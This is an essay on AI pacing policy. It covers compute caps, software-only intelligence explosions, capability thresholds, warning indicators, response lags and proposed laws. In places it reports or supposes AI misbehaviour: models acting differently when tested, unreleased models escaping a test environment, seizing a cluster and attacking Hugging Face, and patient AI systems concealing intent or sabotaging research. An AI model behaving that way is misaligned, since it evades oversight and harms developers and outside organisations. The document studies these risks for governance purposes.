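A lasting cut in compute delays the dangerous level of AI capability much longer if it comes early. One modeller found the same pattern when he applied the AI Futures Project's assumptions about software to an attack that destroyed 90% of the leading developer's compute and damaged the chip supply chain. In his model, an early attack delayed superintelligence by about seven and a half years, but the delay shrank towards six months as the final training run neared completion.

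Most of the time gained by an early cut falls before the critical window, though. A tenfold cut stretches a four-month window to 24 months, whether the cut starts on the day the window opens or two years earlier. The early start adds ten years to the wait for the window, and somebody would have to keep the restriction in force throughout. That seems hard to justify unless nobody can tell when the window is about to open.

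Temporary cuts behave differently. A company working at a sixth of its normal speed makes two months of progress in a year, so a one-year cut delays everything after it by ten months. The delay is the same whenever the cut starts, provided the dangerous level was more than two months away at normal speed. The uncertainty about N doesn't matter much either, because its 80% interval gives a delay of 8.6 to 10.5 months.

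A brief cut in computing power may slow progress slightly more than this, because the growth rate falls by the full factor of ten before it recovers. Suppose effective compute and software efficiency were both growing tenfold a year, and a cut reduces research effort to about a third. Ignoring the fact that ideas get harder to find, the company makes about a ninth of its normal progress in the first six months, compared with a third in the long run.

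The formula also gives a rough estimate of the size of the software part of the overhang that worried Calero. After a long tenfold cut in compute, the company's algorithms are 1.67 times as efficient as they would have been at the same capability without the cut. When the company gets its compute back, capability at first rises about 1.7 times as fast as if there had been no cut. Chips built in the meantime would make the jump bigger.

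### If compute only grows more slowly

Governments are more likely to slow the growth of compute, for example with export controls on chips, than to take away 90% of existing compute. Growth may also slow without government action. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using it. On that estimate, OpenAI would reach a trillion-dollar cluster around 2035 instead of 2030.

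Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth would do to METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, but ideas get harder to find, so efficiency can keep growing at a steady rate only if experiment compute keeps growing too:

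growth rate of algorithms = (λ / β) × growth rate of experiment compute

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Both parts of effective compute then grow in proportion to research compute. Since horizons and compute each grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. If compute growth halved, a horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every fourteen.

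Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share their algorithms but differ in training compute. Models trained with ten times the compute had horizons about 2.8 times as long, and the relationship was similar in both families. It flattened slightly at the highest levels of compute, and the researchers call the evidence limited.

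They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years compared with the trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

The proportional rule holds fairly well when the model changes. With human researchers added as a second input, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The length of the delay is much less certain. If extra compute brings diminishing returns, as the flattening suggests, the delay in reaching week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

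The model's most important assumption is that algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute. Under this assumption, a million AI researchers wouldn't speed up progress without more chips, so AI couldn't improve itself on fixed hardware. Whitfill and colleagues say that this assumption excludes a software-only explosion, and that their forecasts would stop applying if one began.

Recent progress already casts some doubt on the forecasts. METR's time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months instead of every seven, which fits the model only if research compute is growing about twice as fast as before. At the current pace, the best public models would go from 27 hours to a working month of about 167 hours in roughly ten months, well before 2029. METR's newer tasks aren't strictly comparable with the old ones, though, and Tadepalli thinks extra research compute explains much of the speed-up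 at Anthropic. But if AI labour explains a good part of the speed-up, slower growth in compute will delay AI by less than this model predicts.

### Capping capability research at 15%

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a restriction that companies could adopt without giving up any chips. Each company would use at most 15% of its compute for capability research and the rest mainly for serving customers and for safety research, and independent auditors would check the figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think this is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up a more durable arrangement.

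In their example, a company currently spends 64% of its compute on capability research, so a 15% cap would be a 4.3-fold cut. With the same a and b as before, the formula gives progress about 3.1 times slower, with a rescaled 80% interval of 2.2 to 3.7. At 3.1 times slower, the cap would delay the explosion by one year if it were otherwise just under six months away, and by about 25 months if it were otherwise a full year away.

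The formula overestimates the time gained here because it assumes that compute stays fixed after the cut. Research gets 15 per cent of the company's total compute, so research compute grows as the total grows. If the total triples every year, research compute returns to its old level after 16 months.

Whitfill and colleagues' model gives another estimate of the delay. If progress depends on research compute alone, a company with 4.3 times less of it eventually runs behind schedule by however long compute takes to grow 4.3-fold. That is 16 months if compute triples each year, or 12 months if it grows about 4.3-fold a year, the rate Our World in Data reports for the compute used to train notable models since 2010. Training compute and total research compute may grow at different rates, so the exact match with Larsen and Dean's figure is partly luck. Still, a delay of one to two years looks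 reasonable, unless the intelligence explosion is already very close.

The 64% is an invented example, and the result depends on it. For a company that now spends 40% on capability research, the same cap would slow progress by a factor of only about 2.1. Real figures are starting to appear. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the company thinks the public should be able to track, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.

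In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare a cap on AI R&D compute with a deployment lag, a rule that would make companies do their research with AI models at least some months old. They expect the cap to slow progress immediately and the lag to bring its benefits in the longer term. They slightly prefer the cap and would ideally have both.

The cap also shifts the balance from capability work toward safety work. In a version of the example with capability research at 20%, other research rises from 4% to 11% of the company's compute, a roughly ninefold increase relative to capability research. EleutherAI suggested roughly tripling safety investment relative to AI development. The real gain would be smaller because safety research needs people as well as chips, but the cap could both slow capability work and speed up safety work.

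### Whether software can race ahead on the same chips

A freeze or cap on computing power will not slow AI progress for long if AI can improve itself without more hardware. Eth and Davidson argued that soon after AI automates AI research, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Better software would let the same chips run even more of them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls a shortage of compute the best objection to a software-only intelligence explosion, but concludes that it would probably not stop one until its late stages.

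The disagreement is mostly about how well labour can replace compute. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this formula, a thousand times as much labour on the same chips would speed up software progress about 45 times. AI researchers could achieve this by choosing better experiments, catching bugs earlier and learning more from small models. But if most discoveries require large experiments that nobody can shrink, the gains from extra labour will stop much sooner. Whitfill and colleagues model the extreme case, in which extra labour on the same chips brings no gains. We can't easily tell from past growth how much extra labour alone would help, because companies hired researchers and bought chips at the same time.

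Many models express the question as a single number:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

With hardware held fixed, software progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each improvement adds more than enough research to produce the next one. If r is below 1, progress gradually dies out.

How to measure r is disputed because some algorithms work much better at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design barely improves the efficiency of a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Companies have been discovering algorithms and then scaling up compute, so part of the measured gain comes from the extra compute and would disappear if hardware were fixed.

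Davidson expects the correction to be small, because companies probably measure their gains every few months, before compute has grown much. In another invented example, a company's 2026 model takes 3 × 10^25 operations to train, and the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match it, a gain of about 3.3 times. At the 2025 scale of 10^25 operations, the new algorithms give a gain of only 2.5 times.

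Converted into growth rates, that correction lowers r by about a quarter. If r was 2 before the correction, an explosion remains likely, but if it was 1.2, it falls to about 0.9 and the explosion dies out. So even this small correction could change whether we should expect an explosion. Only the companies have the measurements, which Davidson asks them to publish.

A cut in compute slows progress least when people would most need it to. If research relies heavily on experiments and new ideas quickly get harder to find (a = 0.7, b = 1.25), a software-only explosion is unlikely, and a tenfold cut slows progress by a factor of 7.4. If labour replaces compute easily and good ideas remain plentiful (a = 0.3, b = 0.5), an explosion is much more likely, and the same cut slows progress by a factor of only 3.4. Even so, an explosion that would have taken six months would take about 20 months.

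This may be too pessimistic about late cuts, since AIs that do research also run on chips. In Greenblatt's formula, a tenfold cut slows software progress by a factor of 2.8 while people do the research. Once AI does all of it, the cut also removes nine tenths of the labour, and software progress slows by a factor of ten. The size of this extra slowdown depends on how much the number of researchers affects progress. It has little effect in the AI Futures Project's model, where a hundred times as much coding labour only doubles research effort.

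### Limits on single training runs

Most existing compute rules apply to individual training runs. California's SB 53, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A cap on the size of these runs would leave most research compute unrestricted. In one robustness check, Whitfill and colleagues set training at a tenth of research compute, based on Epoch AI's finding that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. A hundred experiments of 10^24 operations use as much compute as one run of 10^26, but each is far below that limit. Using AI systems as researchers doesn't count towards the limit either, since they run on models the company has already trained.

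Final training runs are often smaller than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic used under 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A ban on larger runs would therefore not have affected most of those models. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because people might soon be able to build dangerous systems on computers outside those clusters.

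Vladimir Nesov, another forum user, pointed out in a reply that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that the largest Claude models may well have exceeded 10^26. Other companies' models probably did. The highest figure Our World in Data reports is Epoch AI's estimate of about 9.4 × 10^26 for GPT-6 Astra, but about half of the notable models in that database have no estimate.

Software progress also weakens any fixed threshold. If algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 8 × 10^24 in two years.

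Limits that cover only pretraining miss even more, because developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Kaplan's example of three Claude Sonnet models that predicted text almost equally well after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

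Training compute still matters. Splitting the formula shows the effect of a tenfold cut in only one kind of compute, again with a = 0.5 and b = 1.25.

| What falls tenfold | Formula | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments only | k^(a/(1 + b)) | 1.7 times |
| Final training only | k^(b/(1 + b)) | 3.6 times |
| Both | k^((a + b)/(1 + b)) | 6.0 times |

Final training has the larger effect, even though it uses much less compute, because a developer can't turn better algorithms into a better model without training one. But the 3.6 figure applies to a cut in all the training a company does in a year. A limit on the size of each run doesn't guarantee that cut, since the developer can do more runs. A regulator would have to limit the yearly total, which means checking what the company does with all its chips. With those checks in place, the regulator could cap experiments too.

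## Warning signs, triggers and the delay before anyone responds

A regulator with the power to cap a company's research compute would still have to decide when to use it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why this decision is hard with any new technology, a problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a government could still change the technology easily, but it doesn't know enough about the effects to regulate well. By the time the effects are obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

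AI that helps to build AI worsens both halves of the dilemma. Much of the best evidence is inside the companies. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment because the information could help other developers move faster. Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled much, because METR thought much of it had several plausible interpretations. Also, the more of its research a company has handed to AI, the more it gives up by taking the work back.

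### How irreversible harm changes the value of waiting

Waiting to learn more has an option value, which is the benefit of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't go back. For society as a whole, a sector should switch once

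extra output now > μ × λ × η × L

- μ is the current probability that the technology will ever cause a disaster.
- λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if there is going to be one.
- η is the probability that the sector can't switch back.
- L is the long-run loss from being stuck with the new technology after a disaster.

Each year without a disaster lowers μ. In the paper's example, μ starts at 20% and falls to about 8% after 20 such years. Waiting to learn this is worthwhile only because η is above zero. If every sector could always switch back to the old technology, η would be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive.

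With η at 50%, the most dangerous sector in the example should wait about 40 years. The same formula gives about 22 years if η is 10% and 53 years if switching back is impossible.

Faster improvement in a technology can justify a longer wait before adopting it fully. When Acemoglu and Lensman raised the technology's growth rate in their model from 2.6% to 3.8% a year, full adoption took almost 60 years. This is because more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay loses only a small part of very large future benefits. These timings are based on economic growth rates of a few per cent, so they are not a timetable for AI. The model also covers only the adoption of a technology, not its development.

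The case for waiting depends on how people learn about AI's harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about them over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms come to light only through use. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, causes damage of 3 in each if it is harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without any learning, full adoption is best if the chance of harm is below 33%. If use reveals the harm and people can then withdraw the technology, full adoption is best up to a 49% chance of harm. (This corrects a sign error in the formula for this threshold in Gans's draft.) If they can't withdraw it, full adoption is best only up to 21%, and at 33% it is best to adopt at half scale.

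Gans was mainly thinking of job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. For loss of control, it matters whether people can reverse a step. A company that releases a chatbot can withdraw it after learning what goes wrong, but a company that hands its research to AI may learn this too late to take the work back. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, a later paper by Gans, finds that after-the-fact tools, especially legal liability, work better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. The same problem limits this finding, because liability would do little about a harm that left nobody able to enforce it.

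### Deciding the response in advance

An if-then rule is an agreement, made before a danger appears, that developers or governments will take a certain step if AI systems reach a certain level of capability or risk. This doesn't remove the Collingridge dilemma, but it lets people do the slow negotiating and planning while change is still easy, and leave the date of the step open until the evidence arrives. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments have to build the capacity to act before the risks are unmistakable, because by then it will probably be too late for a proportionate response.

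In 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed a plan of this kind for automated AI research. It was responding to the industry statement on pacing, signed by more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies. IFP thought "pacing" was too vague and defined it in two steps. First, experts specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Then, if a company crosses a threshold, the government gives it incentives to move computing power and staff out of that research. The company could use those resources to serve customers, develop applications, make its models safer or help society withstand attacks.

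IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to draft guidelines for such a shift now, though it doesn't argue that the evidence already justifies one. The guidelines would cover the thresholds, how much human oversight automated research needs, and how to move researchers and chips without ruining the companies. IFP also expects thresholds to make agreement easier, because someone who doubts that AI research will ever speed up dramatically can accept a rule that applies only if it does.

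Under IFP's proposal, crossing a threshold would trigger "consideration" of a shift in resources, so officials would still have to spend time deciding whether to go ahead. That is a reasonable precaution against false alarms, but it leaves part of the debate until time is shortest. IFP also used the older estimate that time horizons double every seven months. If they double every 3.6 months, officials have about half as long to decide.

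### Missed, gamed and badly set thresholds

A threshold is useful only if people can tell when a system has crossed it. Suppose a rule applied to any model with a time horizon of at least eight hours. In January, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, so nobody could have said whether the rule covered it. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that interval spans about a year of progress. Kinniment and colleagues have since used harder tasks, but they too report that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.

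Developers and AI systems could both game a threshold. Companies can train models on almost any task that a computer can grade, so a good score may overstate what a model does in real work. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold could test its model with poor tools to lower its score. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* collects evidence that some models change their behaviour when they detect a test.

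The same report adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven indicators of a coming loss of control, including deception, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without authorisation. It also defines warning levels from 0 (nothing observed) to 5 (control has broken down and corrections don't work). Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, strategic concealment, measurable harm, and cases that combine at least three indicators.

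Such a scale can be hard to apply. In July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment together, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. One official might rate this level 2, as an isolated incident, while another might rate it level 4 because the models seized a cluster and attacked other organisations. If each level required a different response, the developer would have a strong interest in the lower rating.

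Thresholds can also be wrong from the start. One that is too low imposes needless burdens and leads people to ignore the next warning, while one that is too high takes effect after the danger has arrived. Some thresholds are ambiguous. METR points out that a three-year time horizon could describe an AI that does a three-year project with ordinary feedback from a manager, or one that does it entirely alone. None of METR's tasks involves working with a person over several exchanges, so its data can't show which meaning is correct.

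Even a clear signal may not lead to action. In *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against waiting for one. People once expected that an AI caught lying to its makers or trying to escape would alarm the world, but when this happened in experiments, most people showed little concern. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first real disaster to come from a fairly weak AI, because a superintelligence wouldn't make a clumsy attempt that people could survive. People could easily draw the wrong lesson from such a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say that they needed to build better AI for defence. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that research on making viruses more dangerous continued after the COVID pandemic, even though many people suspected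 that a laboratory accident had caused it.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest against waiting for a disaster before making a plan. They think a shock can produce a drastic response if officials have one ready, which is also the reason for writing if-then rules early. But they want to halt frontier development now, and would object to any threshold that AI reaches only when it is too dangerous to stop.

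### What observed misbehaviour predicts

EleutherAI used its model of uncooperative AI to estimate how much developers could learn from a simple warning sign. The sign is whether the misbehaviour they observe at parity exceeds today's level of about 2.5%. Before anyone checks it, 35% of sampled futures end well, meaning the uncooperative share stays below 10%. The table shows how the sign changes that estimate, at parity and when AI labour is five times human labour. In the last two rows, which are derived from EleutherAI's percentages, any reading above today's level counts as an alarm.

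| | At parity | At five times parity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good outcome if observed misbehaviour is at or below today's level | 60% | 79% |
| Chance of a good outcome if it is above today's level | 29% | 22% |
| Bad futures that set off the alarm | 88% | 93% |
| Good futures that set off the alarm | 67% | 49% |

When AI labour equals human labour, the alarm goes off in nearly nine in ten bad futures, but also in two thirds of the good ones. It is more accurate when AI labour is five times human labour, but at EleutherAI's estimate of five months per doubling, that point comes almost a year later. By then, more than a quarter of the futures that end with an uncooperative share above 20% have passed that level.

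The best response to an alarm therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Tripling the monitoring budget after the first reading would waste some money in many cases where things would have gone well anyway. Halting development by mistake would do much more harm, so it needs stronger evidence, and a rule could set a higher threshold for halting than for extra monitoring.

The warning sign works even though uncooperative AI tries to hide its misbehaviour, because new ways of hiding take time to develop and observed misbehaviour usually rises first. At first, hiding also makes monitoring only slightly harder than larger and stranger systems already make it.

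A clean record cannot prove that AI is safe, because for every good future in the sample there is a bad one whose rate of observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the good one's indefinitely. Observed misbehaviour is more informative. By parity, the observed rate in about a third of the sampled futures differs by more than one percentage point from the rate in every good future. If developers observe misbehaviour in 20% of tasks, the true rate is unlikely to be below 10% unless the monitors raise many false alarms.

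These percentages depend on the ranges EleutherAI chose for its inputs. A real warning system would also have to measure misbehaviour the same way each time. Better audits find more misbehaviour even in a model that hasn't changed, as EleutherAI found in Anthropic's published results, so a rising count may reflect worse models or better audits.

EleutherAI proposes saving old models, along with the tests and records of the work they did, and auditing them again with newer methods. Suppose successive audits of the same model find misbehaviour in 2.5%, 3.7%, 4.3% and 4.4% of tasks. The true rate is then probably about 4.5%, and the first audit caught a little over half of the misbehaviour. People can use this pattern to judge how much to trust their current audits, but only after a delay, and EleutherAI doesn't estimate how long the results would take to level off. One way to handle the delay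 is to let only older, better-understood models work on AI development.

### Green, orange and red zones

David Johnston, the main author of EleutherAI's model, has sketched how such measurements could guide policy, using three zones. In the green zone, the risk of takeover is low, the measurements are reliable and there is room for error. The orange zone is a buffer where the risk is still low and measurable, but conditions have worsened and developers or governments have to act to return to green. In the red zone, either the risk is too high or the measurements are no longer reliable.

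The system only has to warn reliably before AI enters the red zone. It isn't required to recognise every case already there, because by then uncooperative AI might be able to corrupt the evidence. This makes the task easier, but people need separate reasons to believe they are starting in the green zone.

The orange zone also has to last longer than the response lag. Suppose, for illustration, that the zone runs from an uncooperative share of 7% to one of 10%, and that the share grows steadily. In EleutherAI's central run, the share takes about 29 months to go from 5% to 10%, so it crosses the zone in about 17 months. In the fastest quarter of the futures that end above 20%, the share rises from 5% to 20% within about 17 months, so the zone lasts less than three and a half months. METR's outside review of Anthropic's July risk report came out 16 weeks (about 3.7 months) after the date it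 covered, and a review with that delay would arrive too late in those futures.

Patient AI systems are the hardest case for this scheme. They behave well almost all the time and wait for a rare chance to gain power without getting caught. Johnston argues that they can't do much damage to safety research while they remain rare. If they can sabotage only one study in 50, the other 49 will probably still reveal what the systems are hiding. If they grow by deliberately spreading their influence, the far more numerous cooperative systems searching for weaknesses should find the method first. He presents this argument as plausible but unproven, and it is weakest if the studies share a blind spot, as Bowkis and colleagues fear for automated alignment research.

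### How far AI moves before anyone responds

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the growth during any delay is

growth = 2^(delay in months / 3.6)

Existing laws give some real delays to use in this formula. California's SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours for incident reports, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

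Requirements that go beyond reporting take longer to start. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The governor signed it in July 2026, but the audits don't start until 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). Some delays have practical reasons. An earlier version of California's SB 53 put off independent audits until 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to a 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly.

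The European Union planned to apply its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in two stages, in August 2026 and August 2027. An amendment moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). These duties cover uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure, so they would do little about automated research inside an AI company, but the delay shows how long a major law can take to apply.

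| Delay | Example | Growth in time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Incident report in New York | 2% | 1% |
| 15 days | Incident report in California | 10% | 5% |
| 3 months | Time between risk summaries in California | 78% | 35% |
| 1 year | Time between audits in Illinois | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 16 months | Postponement of the first EU high-risk duties | 22-fold | 4.9-fold |
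| About 18 months | From the signing of the Illinois law to the start of audits | 32-fold | 5.9-fold |

If the best public models now have a time horizon of 27 hours, a 32-fold increase would raise it to more than five months of full-time human work. Auditors who prepared their methods when the Illinois law was signed would be examining very different systems when the audits began.

The reporting deadlines are short enough, and most of the delay comes before and after the report. Suppose a company takes a month to notice an incident and 15 days to report it, outside experts need 16 weeks to assess it, and the regulator takes two months to order a change. That adds up to just over seven months, during which the time horizon grows fourfold. Cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to three would reduce that growth to about 3.7-fold.

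A reporting deadline also has no effect on incidents the law doesn't cover. According to IFP, neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose that one of its internal models had reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. Two bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and state whether they involved internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would make a capability a legal trigger by requiring a report, but no further action, when an internal model showed, without prompting, that it could substantially speed up AI research.

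A tenfold increase in time horizon does not mean a tenfold increase in risk. The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long a model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that these human times are probably too long, because the people tested knew less about each task than a professional doing it at work. The horizon also depends on the kind of work, and METR found it was 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks than for software tasks.

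Some tasks are worth handing to AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR's tests can't measure the time horizon at 99% reliability. More importantly, the time horizon measures ability, not intent, access or defences. A model with a month-long horizon that cooperates with its overseers may be safer than one with a one-day horizon that hides its mistakes and has access to the company's training systems. The growth figures help show how quickly a rule's assumptions go out of date, but a trigger for loss of control would also have to track how AI systems behave and what they have the power to do.

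## Rules for slowing AI development once AI does the research

Slowing AI development on purpose became a serious proposal inside the industry in 2026. An open letter on pacing, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on July 28. Its signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). They wanted the US government to help develop ways of slowing down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI took a similar position, saying in a statement that it expected the world might have to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

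The question became more urgent that month, when OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the attack forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to slow down to give society time to protect itself. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives who felt they could not safely slow down alone and wanted governments or rivals to impose restraint on everyone.

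That month, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down immediately. He said that AI's growing ability to build its successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and that the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believed researchers could learn much more from current models, so an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Calero's argument about the critical window.

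His follow-up of November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. The law would also block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. Its "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would make developers wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones.

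Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version of this wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the period could grow longer. Safety and security teams may use a new model during the wait, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest and is moving more than 100 people to alignment, security and safeguards.

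Lifland estimates that the proposed legal wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He estimates that the 14-day wait would delay them by two and four weeks, respectively, if Anthropic keeps it up throughout takeoff. He expects postponing the training run to cause a delay of only a few days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate, because even if six more generations of Claude separate us from the systems he fears, six such waits add up to only 12 weeks.

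### Four designs

A few days after the July letter, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four ways for the US government to slow development. The table gives an example of each.

| Design | Example | What auditors check | Where most of the extra time falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute goes to serving customers | Whether any frontier training takes place | The capability level at which the pause starts |
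| Compute shares | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company uses its chips | Low capability |
| Model-age rule | Only models at least 9 months old may do AI research | Which models do AI research | High capability |
| Risk cap | Less than 1% existential risk a month | The safety of the whole operation | Wherever assessors find the most risk |

The AI Futures Project suggests starting with the simplest design and working towards the risk cap, using only one of the two designs in between. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) sorts the options into limits on inputs such as compute, safety gates that a developer must pass before continuing, and limits on how much progress may happen at a time. Leicht also wants to combine them in sequence. In his terms, the risk cap is a safety gate. The model-age rule is closer to an input limit because it restricts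 the AI labour available for research, although Amodei calls his version a speed limit.

Leicht separates pacing from safety legislation. Someone could oppose detailed safety rules but still want slower progress, so that people defending computer systems have time to adapt and fewer rules are needed. He expects politicians to act eventually, and thinks they will do something crude, such as shutting down a company or two, if nobody has prepared a workable method.

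### Stopping for a while

The government could impose a pause by requiring companies to use their compute only to serve customers and leave the rest idle. The AI Futures Project thinks this would need almost no preparation, because auditors would only have to confirm that no frontier training was going on. But companies could generate training data in advance, and their engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently. Both would add to the overhang.

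A pause before the critical window gains little, as Calero argued. The AI Futures Project treats pausing as a stopgap until rules allowing some training are ready, and would skip it if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away.

A company could also pause by itself. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes a developer that stops capability research, defines the pause to suit its own teams, and moves the staff to alignment and products. It resumes training if no other developer pauses. This is much easier to arrange than an industry-wide definition of a pause, but the company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals are responding.

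### Dividing up the compute

Under the second design, a company must use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That leaves 5% for capability research. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would advance capability as much as another 5% of compute would, so progress would continue as if the company spent 10% on capability research.

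A company could cheat by paying another firm to generate training data with the company's models and then buying the data, because the compute would count as serving a customer. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' conversations. Auditors inside the company would check the compute figures and compliance with these bans, and protected whistleblowers could report violations.

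In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero instead proposes a hard cap on total research compute, a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap, and a separate limit on individual training runs in case companies evade the other two. A cap suits dangers that appear suddenly, because it limits the amount of compute directly. A tax suits harms that grow gradually, and lets a company pay for the research it values most. The tax also slows research less over time, since companies will pay more as the rewards of research grow. This releases some of the overhang, but it may happen just as AI becomes most dangerous.

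### Letting only older models do AI research

The third design is a deployment lag, which elifland and romeo compared with a compute cap. Under a nine-month lag, a model that finished training in January could start doing AI research in October. If time horizons keep growing at the rate METR currently measures, the model's time horizon would by then be less than a fifth of the newest model's.

Barring a new model from AI research for nine months limits the danger of it shaping its successor. During that time it can't sabotage the research or align the next model with itself, and people have time to find out what is wrong with it. Customers may also use the model before it contributes to research, so the public would see new capabilities sooner relative to when the company uses them internally.

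Auditors would have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. Amodei's version applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its models in many small steps might never trigger the wait. In the estimates, Lifland generously assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement.

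### When the extra time comes
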